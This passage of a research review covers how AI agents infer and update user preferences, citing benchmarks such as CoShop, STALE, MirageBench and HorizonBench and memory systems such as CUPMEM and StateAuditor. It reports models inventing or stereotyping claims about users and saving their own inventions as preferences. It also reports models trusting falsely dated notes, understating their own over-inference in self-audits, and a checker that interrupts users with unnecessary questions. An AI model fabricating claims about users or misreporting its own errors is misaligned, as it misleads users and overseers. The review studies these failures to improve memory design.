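|---|---|
| Rank by overall popularity | 16.5% |
| Treat the count as strength of liking | 13.4% |
| Find programmes similar to those watched | 10.7% |
| Treat every programme as watched or not, with equal confidence | 10.5% |
| Watched or not, with confidence weights | 8.6% |

This is good evidence that a system predicts better when it separates whether a viewer likes a programme from how sure it is of that. But c is a weight, so it can't be read as a probability. If a viewer has watched one of 42 similar programmes, once, that programme has a weight of 41 and the others have a weight of 1 each. If the recommender has to give all 42 the same prediction, and there is no penalty, the best prediction is 0.5. That number depends on setting α to 40, so it doesn't show that the viewer would like half of the programmes. An agent that needs to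 be 75% confident before it books can't compare such a score with its threshold until somebody has checked how often scores of that size turn out right.

For the television data, Hu and colleagues replaced r in the formula with log(1 + r/ε), where ε is 10⁻⁸, because some boxes recorded the same programme hundreds of times. This gives a hundred showings only about a quarter more weight than one, which suits evidence that is mostly repetition, such as a recorder set once and then forgotten. The formula looks too generous to brief viewing, since watching 1% of a programme gets three quarters of the weight of watching all of it, and a viewer flipping through the channels does that constantly. Hu and colleagues mention that a simple remedy is to count a programme as liked only if r is above some minimum.

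### Gifts, sleeping viewers and regretted clicks

A purchase can be a gift or, as Hu and colleagues point out, can disappoint the buyer. A television can be on while the viewer is asleep. An unwatched programme is even harder to interpret, because the viewer may dislike it, may never have heard of it, or may have been watching something else at the time. Every unwatched programme therefore gets the lowest weight.

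A purchase is weaker evidence of a shopper's taste if it might be a gift, and the agent can calculate how much weaker. In the earlier hotel example, people who liked being near the venue chose the near hotel 73% of the time and others chose it 27% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 2.7. Suppose shoppers' choices of scarf follow the same pattern when they buy for themselves, but half of all scarves are gifts, and half of gifts are bright whatever the buyer's own taste. Someone who likes bright scarves then buys a bright one 61.5% of the time, and someone who doesn't buys one 38.5% of the time. The ratio falls to 1.6, and one purchase raises the agent's confidence from 50% to only 61.5%. If the shopper asked for gift wrapping, the purchase is hardly evidence of their own taste.

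An account can also belong to more than one person. Hu and colleagues expected their recommender to do better for heavy viewers because it had more data on them, but it did about equally well for everyone except people with almost no history. They suggest that the most heavily used set-top boxes belong to households where several people watch the same television. A booking assistant on a family account would have the same problem, and more data wouldn't help unless the assistant could tell who made each booking.

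The common problem with clicks is regret, as when a headline or a low price attracts someone who is sorry a few seconds later. Whether the agent can detect that regret depends on what the service records. Deezer's *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) explains that the music service treats listening to a song as positive and skipping it as negative, where a skip usually means dropping the track within 30 seconds. If a listener starts a song and immediately changes their mind, the record shows both events, whereas a shop that logs only clicks would record a regretted click as interest. Deezer still describes its data as noisy. For example, a listener may skip a favourite song because they heard it that morning.

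People replay songs far more than they rewatch films or reread books, so a music service soon has enough listens that one odd choice matters little. A travel assistant may have only two hotel bookings and no evidence of whether the traveller regretted either.

Amatriain and colleagues say that ratings are in many cases more reliable than behaviour, which sounds right, but neither their experiments nor Hu and colleagues' test compared the two for the same people. Such a comparison would need to record what each person said they wanted, what they then chose, and whether they were later glad of their choice. Without that last record, a researcher who finds that someone asked for healthy recipes but clicked on cakes can't tell whether the request or the clicks better reflected the person's preferences.

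### What keeping a default reveals

People often stay with whatever is already in front of them. Television has a simple version of this, because the channel keeps playing until the viewer does something about it. Hu and colleagues found many cases of a box staying on one channel for hours. They assumed that the viewer had chosen the first programme and cared less and less about the ones that followed. The recommender therefore multiplied the count for the t-th programme after a channel change by

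e^(−(2t − 6)) / (1 + e^(−(2t − 6)))

The formula halves the third programme's count and cuts the fifth's to about 2%. The researchers picked its two constants by experiment, so it reflects what improved predictions rather than how many people were still watching.

A default in a booking form works much like a channel nobody has changed. A researcher can measure its influence by assigning it at random. In an invented example, a travel site preselects the refundable fare for half its customers and the non-refundable fare for the other half. In the first group 80% end up with the refundable fare, and in the second 40% do. If nobody deliberately goes against the default, 40% of customers would choose the refundable fare either way, 20% would choose the non-refundable fare either way, and the remaining 40% take whichever fare the site preselects.

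If a customer kept a preselected refundable fare, there is a 50% chance that they would have chosen it anyway and a 50% chance that they went along with the form. A customer who switched away from it almost certainly wanted the other fare. So the agent should learn a lot from a changed default but only a little from an accepted one, which rules out the 20% who would have switched.

Some customers who went along with the form may not have noticed the choice, some may have noticed and not cared, and some may have taken the preselection as advice from a site that knows more about fares than they do. The experiment can't distinguish between these groups. The agent could ask customers for their reasons, and the last group might be grateful for an explanation.

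### Telling a change of taste from noise

The earlier formula for ageing an entry requires an estimate of how often preferences change. Asking people the same question a year apart and counting how many answers differ overstates this rate, because some answers would have differed even if the question had been repeated the same afternoon.

If people report a yes-or-no preference correctly nine times in ten, 82% will give the same answer when researchers ask twice on one day. Suppose that only 74% repeat their first answer a year later. If s is the share whose preference stayed the same, then 0.74 = 0.82 × s + 0.18 × (1 − s), which gives s = 87.5%. So only 12.5% of people changed their preference, less than half of the 26% who changed their answer. An agent that used 26% as the rate of change would discard old entries much too fast.

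The calculation needs preferences measured again after both a short gap and a long one. Medical researchers who ask patients about treatment preferences would need the same two measurements, but a patient's health may also change in between. A patient who refuses a ventilator while well and accepts one while ill may have changed their mind, or may always have had a preference that depended on the illness. In the second case, the scope of the recorded preference was too broad, and reducing confidence in the record as it aged, at any rate, would not have corrected it.

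A second approach is to build a model in which tastes can shift and see whether it predicts better. Koren and Bell, in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, a survey written soon after a public competition to predict Netflix film ratings, show how models that take time into account can improve accuracy. Such a gain shows that the date of a rating helps predict it, but not, on its own, that anyone's taste in films has changed, because people can also start rating more strictly or let someone else use their account.

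Hu and colleagues also found that the recommender's predictions got worse when they trained it on less than four weeks of viewing, and improved very little when they used more. They put this down partly to television schedules, which change with the seasons. Old viewing may be little help in predicting next week's viewing because the programmes have gone, even though the viewer still likes hospital dramas as much as ever. Travel doesn't follow television schedules, so a travel assistant has no reason to copy the four-week figure.

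### Preferences the user hasn't formed yet

All of this assumes that the user has a preference and that the agent's job is to find it. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that users often don't have one, because they don't know enough about the options. For example, someone buying their first hiking boots may know their size and budget but have never heard of lugs, the studs on the sole that determine which ground is safe to walk on, so they can't say how deep the lugs should be.

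Their model of such users is called CoPref. The user has a target item, x*, the one that would suit them best, and a set F of features that matter. The preferred value of each feature is whatever value x* has. At turn t of a conversation, the user has formed preferences about only some of the features, the set S_t. Most earlier work assumes an expert user, for whom S_t equals F from the start. In CoPref the set starts small, and a feature joins it only when the agent gives the kind of help that the feature requires:

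- *Search features*, such as price or size, need only a question.
- *Experience features* need examples, because the user will know what they like when they see it.
- *Credence features* need an explanation. Few people can choose between viscose and lyocell until somebody tells them how the two fabrics differ.

The earlier formula for the value of asking assumed that the user's answer reveals what they want. If the user has no view yet, the agent can't learn one from the answer and should not become more confident. For example, asking a traveller "Would you like a semi-flexible fare?" may achieve nothing. The agent can help them form a preference by explaining that they could change the date free of charge but wouldn't get their money back if they cancelled.

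Saracay and colleagues checked the model with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater, 28% of whom said they were very familiar with sweaters. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Those who asked for help could then answer again. Every participant asked for help at least once, and they stated a preference after 85% of requests for examples and 75% of requests for explanations. Gender was the only feature that all participants treated the same way, but requests for explanations were concentrated in a few technical features, such as shoulder style. An agent can therefore learn from earlier users which features are likely to need explaining, though not what a particular user already knows.

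The study makes a convincing case that people can't always answer straight away, but it is less convincing about the effect of the help. It counted a preference as "unlocked" if the participant wrote anything in the box, and it had no comparison group that got a second chance to answer without help. It also didn't repeat the questions a week later, so by the standard of the film studies, nobody yet knows whether a preference formed in thirty seconds from three photographs is as stable as one the user already had.

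### An agent that searches well and still fails

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark in which an agent talks with a simulated CoPref user for up to five turns, searches a catalogue of clothes, films or books, and recommends five items. The user picks one, judging only by the preferences they have formed by then. The pair succeeds if the user picks the target item, which a real person bought or rated highly. Each catalogue has 100 test users and about 27,000 to 39,000 items.

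The models rarely failed because they couldn't find items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it was given all of the user's preferences at the outset, but 27.6% of the time when it had to talk to the user. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time with users who could answer any question, but 27.7% of the time with users who needed examples or explanations for some features. The table shows the best results among the five models, and GPT-4.1 mini's results when Saracay and colleagues gave it the user's purchase or rating history.

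| | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best success rate of any model | 56% | 46% | 20% |
| Largest share of preferences the user had formed by the end | 54% | 40% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 mini's success rate, without history | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini's success rate, with history | 34% | 24% | 14% |

None of the models explained technical features unprompted, so the credence features stayed locked. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked users to confirm things they had already said. When agents showed examples, they tended to describe only the features the user had already mentioned. Saracay and colleagues replaced these descriptions with complete ones, and GPT-4.1 mini's average success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

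Saracay and colleagues report that giving an agent the user's purchase history, from which it could infer preferences, produced neither of the benefits they had hoped for to a significant degree. For both models they tested, the success rate was lower with the history in all three catalogues. Users also ended the conversation with fewer preferences formed (37% instead of 54% for clothes with GPT-4.1 mini). Perhaps the agents relied on the history and did less to get users to talk about what they wanted. That would be a mistake for a first purchase in an unfamiliar category, where past choices are little guide and the user has the most to learn.

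The percentages aren't reliable estimates of how often real shoppers would be disappointed. A language model played the users, and the benchmark sorted features into the three types by applying a rule to each person's past choices instead of asking anyone. A language model also identified which features each of the agent's questions referred to, and it was right 74% of the time, so agents sometimes got no credit for a good question. Requiring one particular sweater out of 37,000 is also harsh, because a real shopper might be happy with dozens of them. Stronger models have appeared since the test.

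CoPref's assumption that the target item is fixed before the conversation begins matters more than any of these. Saracay and colleagues write about users "constructing" preferences, but the user only becomes aware of what the target item implies, and the agent can't talk the user into wanting something else. Real people are more open to influence. A shopper who sees three crew-neck sweaters and one V-neck may settle on a crew neck, but might have chosen a V-neck after seeing different pictures. The agent would then record an explicit preference that its own choice of examples had partly produced, and it should treat that preference as less settled than one the user already had.

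## Benchmark tests with outdated preferences

When a user moves house or breaks a leg, an agent should immediately lose confidence in some of the preferences it has recorded, but not others. STALE, a benchmark that Chao and colleagues released in May 2026, tests whether language models do this when the user never says that anything has changed. It has 400 invented scenarios with three questions each. Each scenario includes an older remark by the user and a newer one that undermines it, within a history of 50 conversations. The histories average about 152,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly the length of a novel.

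### Two kinds of conflict and three kinds of question

In a *co-referential* conflict, both remarks concern the same attribute, as with the user who lived in Seattle and now has a flat in Portland. In a *propagated* conflict, the newer remark is about something else, and the agent has to work out how it affects the older one, as with the cyclist who broke a leg.

Language models wrote the remarks and the conversations around them, starting from a list of 104 attributes such as commuting, allergies and debt. Team members then checked every scenario and edited or rejected the weak ones. The other conversations in each history come from an older benchmark. Chao and colleagues removed any that might confirm or contradict the change, so the newer remark is the only evidence of it.

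For the injured cyclist, the three questions would be:

- *State resolution*: does the user still commute by bike?
- *Premise resistance*: since the user enjoys cycling to work every day, can you recommend a scenic route for tomorrow?
- *Implicit policy adaptation*: I have a meeting at the office tomorrow morning, so what's the best way to get there?

Only the first question draws attention to the possibility of a change. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, marked all the answers.

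### What the models got right and wrong

The table gives results from May 2026. In each cell, the first figure is for co-referential conflicts and the second is for propagated ones. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems that store and retrieve notes for a language model, here GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Recognised the change | Resisted the false premise | Adapted its behaviour | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
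| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92%, 69% | 30%, 14% | 71%, 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76%, 42% | 4%, 3.5% | 39%, 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35%, 9% | 2%, 2% | 29%, 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30%, 9.5% | 0%, 0% | 11%, 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5%, 21.5% | 1%, 0.5% | 23.5%, 7.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMEM | 91%, 89% | 78%, 75% | 32%, 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best general model. On co-referential conflicts, it recognised 92% of changes when asked directly but resisted the false premise in only 30% of cases. So it could usually tell that the user had left Seattle, but would often still recommend things to do there if the request assumed they still lived there.

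When a user states such a premise in their own words, it is evidence, so an assistant should not always resist it. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that a user has moved to Portland, and the user then asks for a plumber near their flat in Seattle. If people who still live in Seattle are 20 times as likely to ask this as people who have left, the agent's confidence that the user lives in Seattle should rise from 5% to 51%. The user may also have moved but kept the old flat. In STALE, though, the misleading requests refer to "the user" in the third person, as if written by someone who didn't know about the change, so they carry little evidence of this kind. An answer also passes if it helps with the request but mentions the change. The low scores therefore do show a failure, but a real assistant would face a harder decision and should sometimes ask the user.

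### New evidence that does not govern the answer

LightMem was the best of five existing memory systems, so Chao and colleagues examined where it went wrong. They checked whether the newer remark was among the 20 notes that LightMem retrieved for each question.

| Question type | Newer remark retrieved | Older remark ranked first | Wrong answers when the newer remark was retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
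| State resolution | 77.5% | 88.2% | 56.1% |
| Premise resistance | 77.5% | 84.5% | 99.0% |
| Implicit policy adaptation | 67.8% | 25.5% | 78.6% |

Better retrieval would therefore fix only some of the errors. In one scenario, a user moved from Seattle to Austin. LightMem answered correctly that the user had moved. But when the request was for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, LightMem ranked the old Seattle note first and the best Austin note tenth, and began its answer with advice about Seattle.

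The trouble began when LightMem stored the newer remark. It retrieved the three most closely related notes, which included the older remark in 60.5% of cases, but marked only 3.3% of those older remarks for an update. Without an update, both versions stayed in memory with nothing to show which was current.

Chao and colleagues also measured how much attention two Qwen models gave to each part of the history while answering. When the models answered correctly, they tended to give relatively more attention to the newer conversation than to the older one. There was little sign that they had connected the two conversations before reaching the question. The samples were small, and attention doesn't show what caused the answers, but the pattern fits what happened with LightMem, where old and new evidence were stored together and the question determined which one prevailed.

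### Deciding what is current before the user asks

CUPMEM, the prototype that Chao and colleagues built in response, settles these conflicts when it stores new information:

1. After each conversation, the system picks out remarks that might change what is true of the user and files them under ten areas, such as "health and mobility" or "routine and transport".
2. It searches for older entries that each remark might affect. It looks in the same area, in areas that common sense connects to it, and at a limited number of entries elsewhere. A broken leg belongs under health, but the search also covers transport.
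3. A language model decides whether each older entry should stay, be replaced, be retired, or have its current value marked as unknown. "Unknown" is for cases where the old value is no longer safe to assume and nothing has taken its place.
4. When a question arrives, the system answers from the active entries only. If the question presupposes a retired entry, the system blocks that premise.

The "unknown" verdict resembles the earlier formula, in which confidence falls to the base rate when the user has probably formed the preference afresh. If the agent no longer knows how the cyclist gets to work, it should assume whatever it would assume about anyone with a broken leg.

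CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, well above Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is strong evidence that a weak model can handle outdated entries if it deals with them one at a time, as they become outdated. The method cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. It also depends on a fixed list of areas, so it could miss a preference that fits none of them.

The search for affected entries produces many false matches. *TRACE* (September 2026), which describes a later memory system, reports a run with a Qwen model on STALE's 200 propagated conflicts. A first pass proposed 5,610 pairs of an event and a memory it might affect, and a stricter check accepted 385 (7%). An agent that acted on the first pass would retire many valid preferences.

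### Why behaviour lags behind recognition

CUPMEM recognised about 90% of changes but adapted its behaviour in only 32% of co-referential conflicts and 43% of propagated ones. The automatic judge's strict marking explains part of this gap. People checked 80 answers to the adaptation questions and accepted 42, including 7 that the judge had rejected. If the judge was equally strict with CUPMEM, the true figures would be about 38% and 52%, still far below 90%.

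Sun and He (2026) suggest a further reason in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*. A plan for a weekend in Seattle may assume that the user still lives there without saying so, and then checking the plan's claims won't reveal the mistake. They gave GPT-5.5 draft answers to STALE's questions and had it list the outdated assumptions. It found 88% of them in answers about whether something had changed, all of them in answers to requests with a false premise, and 38% in open-ended plans and recommendations.

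Their system, StateAuditor, therefore also lists what has changed about the user and checks whether the draft fits each current value. For each change, a language model has to quote the older and newer remarks, and ordinary code confirms that both quotations are in the memory and that the newer one is later. A verified change can then trigger a rewrite of the draft.

In August 2026, Sun and He ran this on all of STALE. Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, wrote the drafts, and GPT-5.5 judged the answers.

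| | Recognised the change | Resisted the false premise | Adapted its behaviour | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 with retrieved excerpts | 61.5%, 29.0% | 21.5%, 12.5% | 63.5%, 49.0% | 39.5% |
| The same drafts after checking and rewriting | 80.0%, 63.0% | 80.5%, 62.0% | 80.5%, 75.5% | 73.6% |

The first row doesn't show that Claude Sonnet 5 is worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Gemini had the full history and Sun and He gave Claude only short excerpts. These included both the older and the newer remark just 58% of the time. But a newer model still has the weakness with false premises. The second row shows that a model's behaviour can match its recognition if something checks the finished answer against the user's current situation.

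Checking can also do harm. In tests where nothing had changed, the full system still rewrote about 80% of answers, mostly by adding a question to the user. Judges from three model families rated 56% to 94% of these questions unnecessary. Sun and He also tested a version that asked no questions and rewrote only answers that relied on outdated information. It rewrote 3% of the answers that needed no change and still scored 72.3% on STALE. The full system scored 1.3 points higher, but needed many interruptions to do so. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, the system did not significantly improve results.

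### When an outdated note looks new

In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) varied the size of the model and the appearance of the outdated note. They tested four versions of Qwen3, an open model, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each of the 300 short scenarios had three possible actions and one right answer, so they didn't need a model to judge the results.

In half of the scenarios, the model needed a stored fact, such as the user's usual airline, but the only fact in memory was outdated. The models acted on it 92% to 100% of the time. Hu and Ramachandran call this over-trust, which seems harsh because the models had no sign that the user's airline had changed. An agent with one old piece of evidence and nothing against it should usually follow it.

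The other scenarios are more informative because the prompt also contained the right answer. In one, a calendar lists a meeting in Room B, but an old note lists it in Room A. The table shows how often the models followed the old note. It also shows how often they were right in a separate comparison of three ways to present such a conflict.

| | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
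| Followed a plain outdated note | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Followed a note made to look as current as possible | 63% | 72% | 93% | 100% |
| Right with both items unmarked | 49% | 43% | 37% | 41% |
| Right with source and date on each item | 79% | 72% | 90% | 95% |
| Right with the outdated item removed | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The larger models ignored an old note without a false date but were the most easily misled by one with a false recent date. The effect appeared even when the note was dated just one day after the calendar entry, and larger gaps made little difference. In a separate check, the larger models read dates more accurately, which may be why a false date misled them more.

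Newer evidence about a changeable fact normally deserves more weight, but here the answer was wrong because the calendar had more authority than the note. When Hu and Ramachandran restored the label identifying the note as a note, the effect of the later date disappeared. Removing this label made models 23 to 39 percentage points more likely to follow the note, averaged over the other conditions. So these models could weigh source against age when the source was labeled.

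A memory system could easily create false dates by accident. Suppose an agent tidies its notes every month and dates each one by its latest edit. A three-year-old preference for an aisle seat would then look newer than last week's request for a window seat. Each entry should carry the date when the user gave the evidence, however often the agent rewrites the note.

Hu and Ramachandran found similar reliance on outdated facts in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They also found that most of the Qwen models relied more on the same wrong information when it was labelled as a document, which showed that the problem isn't specific to memory.

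### One obsolete fact among four

The models in these tests had to notice a conflict and decide which side was current. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) made the second step easier by numbering the facts and telling the models that a higher number replaces a lower one. For example, an early fact gives Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one gives Thomas Kyd, so the right answer under the test's rule is Kyd.

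Each of 74 questions had two sets of four facts. The first set contained the current fact and three unrelated ones. In the second set, the obsolete fact replaced one of the unrelated facts. This swap reduced accuracy from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 cases where the swap made a right answer wrong, the model gave the obsolete answer.

Qwen2.5's accuracy over 100 questions fell from 45% to 32% when Poikarayil and colleagues raised the number of retrieved facts from about 4 to about 34, even though the current fact was present every time.

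The obsolete answers in this test were often true in the real world, as Beaumarchais is, so the models may have favored answers they had learned in training. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this. A traveller's old seat preference has no such advantage, so an agent may drop it more easily. An old preference that most people share could be a closer parallel.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, November 2026) reduces this worry because both the old and the new facts were true in their time. The benchmark uses 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. Murshed compared two memory systems on 468 test questions. Both systems ranked the same statement first for each question, but one had removed old versions of the facts and the other had kept them further down the list. When the statements carried no dates, answers were more accurate with the system that had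 removed old versions, by 29.5 percentage points with one language model and 65.6 with another.

Like STALE, all three papers report that a model can receive current information and still use an outdated version. Poikarayil and colleagues gave their models a plain contradiction and a rule for resolving it, while STALE required models to infer that there was a conflict. The models that failed the easier test were small, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, so its error rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

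### Removing old entries without losing the evidence

These results favour keeping outdated entries out of the language model's input, which doesn't require deleting them. An agent can keep all the evidence, like the tutoring system described earlier, and show the model only the current conclusion with its source and date. Keeping the evidence also helps with questions about the past, such as where the user used to stay. If the agent can't tell which of two entries is current, it should tell the model so, because picking one would hide uncertainty that might make it worth asking the user.

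The agent first has to notice that two statements are about the same thing. Murshed tested a method that matched statements by full name. It ranked the current fact first for 97.2% of questions when every statement used the full name, but for 16.9% when later statements used short forms such as a surname. Preferences are probably harder to match. For example, "I always end up climbing over people" bears directly on "prefers window seats", but the two have no words in common.

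### Benchmarks in which something has always changed

Every STALE scenario contains a change, so the benchmark can't penalise an agent for doubting too much. An answer to the direct question passes if it recognises that the old information may no longer hold. An agent that said this about every entry would get full marks on those questions but be exhausting to use. Doubting too much can also reduce accuracy. When Sun and He used a weaker model to check for outdated assumptions, accuracy on ordinary questions about past conversations fell from 60% to 43%. *PACMI* (2026), an October paper, describes a test set of 100 cases, each of which includes a related memory that is still valid, so a system that treats too many memories as outdated will lose marks.

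STALE also treats some changes as more certain than they are. In one scenario, a user who had got used to life in Portland later mentions that dry heat drove a bark scorpion indoors and into their boot. The intended conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they might be on a long visit to Arizona. A careful agent would become less confident that the user lives in Portland and perhaps ask, but the adaptation questions require it to act as if the user has moved.

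STALE also does not test whether an agent can restore an old preference. Its designers chose question dates when the change would still apply, so no question comes after the broken leg has healed. CUPMEM keeps retired entries in an archive but reconsiders only active ones, so the cyclist would probably have to mention cycling again before the system took it into account.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests preferences that are more like those an assistant encounters. It has 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and from then on prefers direct frameworks, without saying so. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of 25 models, at 52.8%, in results dated November 2026. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, perhaps partly because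 Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had got wrong without the conversation history. When models answered wrongly about a changed preference, they chose the old preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 percentage points.

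To make the changes realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named an event they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, before the event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that change was presumably the ordinary inconsistency found in studies where people rate the same film twice.

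If so few events change preferences this much, an agent that learns only that an event has happened should usually keep the old preference at somewhat lower confidence. Suppose 100 users mention a new job and 18 of them now want a different kind of hotel. An agent that stays 82% confident in the old preference for all 100 is perfectly calibrated, but it would score zero on a test of only the 18 who changed. HorizonBench is fairer than this because it includes unchanged preferences too, and its events usually hint at the new preference. But like STALE, it records the model's answer and not its confidence.

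The evidence has other weaknesses. Language models wrote the conversations in both benchmarks, and each STALE history contains one sudden change, while real tastes also drift or change several times. The judging looks sound for STALE, where the automatic judge agreed with people on 95.8% of 240 answers. It looks less sound for StateAuditor, because GPT-5.5 both rewrote the answers and judged them. A Gemini judge gave nearly the same overall score, but two people who marked the same 100 items for a related version of the system agreed only slightly more than chance would predict.

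## Benchmark tests with inferred and misapplied preferences

Besides relying on outdated preferences, an agent can store claims about a user that never had any support, or apply a well-supported preference to an unrelated situation. The simplest way to provoke unsupported claims is to tell a model very little about someone and then ask it for something personal.

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) uses a benchmark called MirageBench. It contains 150 invented people, each with a hidden profile of 15 attributes such as job, diet and living situation. The model sees only three remarks from each person. For example, one person mentions working as a software engineer at a Seattle startup, going rock climbing last weekend, and having a cat that knocked over the coffee this morning. The model then has to write the person a dating profile and a letter of recommendation, plan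 them a weekend in an unfamiliar city, choose them a $100 birthday gift, describe their home, and guess what stresses them most.

### Four types of claim

Twelve models from seven families made 143,616 claims about these people. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, picked out the claims and sorted them into four types:

- *Grounded* claims restate what the user said, such as "enjoys rock climbing".
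- *Reasonable* claims go one common-sense step further, such as "might be a night owl" about someone who mentioned watching anime until 4 a.m.
- *Stereotype* claims rely on a group the user belongs to, such as "has a modern and functional apartment" about the software engineer.
- *Fabricated* claims have no support at all, such as "wants to meet someone who shares a passion for adventure" about a climber with a cat.

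The over-inference rate is the share of claims that are stereotyped or fabricated. A person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, at 35%, and Qwen3-8B the highest, at 49%. The average was 42%, and about three quarters of that was fabrication rather than stereotype. The rate varied more by task than by model, ranging from 27% to 58% across tasks (the paper's abstract gives the upper figure as 59%).

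| Task | Grounded | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the home | 15% | 20% | 38% | 58% |
| Letter of recommendation | 12% | 8% | 40% | 48% |
| Main source of stress | 22% | 9% | 31% | 40% |
| Weekend itinerary | 26% | 10% | 29% | 39% |
| Dating profile | 34% | 5% | 24% | 29% |
| Birthday gift | 40% | 9% | 18% | 27% |

### Requests that invite invention

The prompt for the home was "Describe what you think my apartment/home looks like", and a user who asks that wants a guess. Any answer has to mention furniture or light, and three remarks about work, climbing and a cat give little basis for either. The prompt for the letter included "Make it convincing", which is hard to do without listing achievements. The models also had a general instruction to be specific and personalised.

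The scoring adds to the problem because it ignores what the request implies. If a user asks for a weekend itinerary and the model writes that the user is planning a trip, the claim counts as fabricated unless one of the three remarks mentions travel. Sun and colleagues accept that this makes the rate an upper bound for such tasks.

The overall rate therefore depends on the choice of tasks. It falls from 42% to 37% without the home descriptions, and to 34% without the letters as well. Even the gift task, which a model can base on stated hobbies, has a rate of 27%. So tasks that invite a model to invent details explain some of the over-inference, but far from all of it.

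The rate also measures whether claims are supported, not whether they are true. The judge labelled an unsupported claim as over-inference even if it happened to match the hidden profile. An assumption based on a user's group can be a sensible default, as long as the agent doesn't state it as a fact about the user. But none of the four definitions depends on how firmly the model makes a claim, so the benchmark gives little or no credit for appropriate hedging.

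Specific information did displace some stereotypes. All 12 models over-inferred less about the 50 people who defied expectations, such as a male kindergarten teacher who knits and deadlifts 500 pounds, than about the 50 who fit expectations. The over-inference rate was 37% for the first group and 45% for the second.

The models were far more careful when asked to list what they could reasonably infer from the remarks and explain why. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of those claims incorrect. The 42% measures unsupported claims rather than incorrect ones, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the low range suggests that much of the invention comes from the kind of writing the user requests. An invented detail in a dating profile does little harm if the user reads the draft and corrects it, but it does more if the assistant later saves it as a preference entry and so treats its own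 words as evidence about the user.

### Inferred entries that pile up

In a smaller test, each model kept a written memory of the user over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 had an average of 18.5 inferred attributes in memory after the first round and 125 after the eighth. Nine of the 12 models added entries at a nearly constant rate. The five models whose memories grew fastest removed only 0.4% to 5% of their entries each round. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.4-nano removed 70% to 82% each round, which would lose good entries along with bad ones.

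Sun and colleagues call this a pilot because it used only two invented people and told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. Some of the growth must come from that instruction. It explains the lack of correction less well, since it allowed the models to remove contradicted entries, and Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because of a later remark. For example, GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. That remark doesn't directly contradict the entry, since the user might know big cities from work. It should make the agent less confident, but a memory that only lists attributes can't record a change in confidence.

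### When a model audits its own claims

The model could catch these claims before saving them if it could recognize them in its own responses. After each response, Sun and colleagues asked the model to list its claims and sort them into the same four types.

The audit was moderately useful for comparing responses from the same model. If one response has more over-inference than the model's median response and another has less, the *AUROC* is the chance that the model reports more over-inference in the worse one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It ranged from 0.58 for Qwen3-8B to 0.83 for Qwen3.6-plus, and eight of the 12 models reached at least 0.75. Sun and colleagues describe this as a model ranking its own claims, but the calculation compares whole responses, because the model and the judge didn't pick out the same claims. A memory filter needs to find individual unsupported sentences,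 and these figures don't show that a model can do that.

Models with lower admitted rates of over-inference tended to have higher rates according to the judge (rank correlation −0.60). Qwen3-8B had the lowest admitted rate (13%) and the highest judged rate (49%), while Kimi-K2.5 had the highest admitted rate (58%) and a judged rate of 43%.

With 12 models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from −0.90 to +0.06. Much of the negative correlation comes from two small models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, and the correlation among the other ten is −0.33. This is weak evidence for a real reversal, but it is enough reason not to choose a model because it reports few problems, especially as models seem to differ in how strictly they apply the labels. Qwen3-8B, for example, called most of its own inferences reasonable. A developer could use the audit to flag a model's weaker responses, with a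 threshold set for that model, but would need an outside judge to compare models.

### Records with evidence, scope and status

Sun and colleagues recommend that a memory system mark each entry as stated, inferred with a link to the evidence, or generated without evidence. The HabitusMem records described earlier give the evidence, scope and status of each claim, and Lu and colleagues tested whether these fields help an agent. They trained a fairly small model, the *writer*, to turn a user's history and current request into a short list of records. A much larger model then answers the request from those records.

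The main test was PersonaMem-v2, a set of 5,000 multiple-choice questions about simulated users whose preferences change. The table shows the share of correct answers with each of two answering models.

| What the answering model received | Qwen3.5-397B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.6% | 26.6% |
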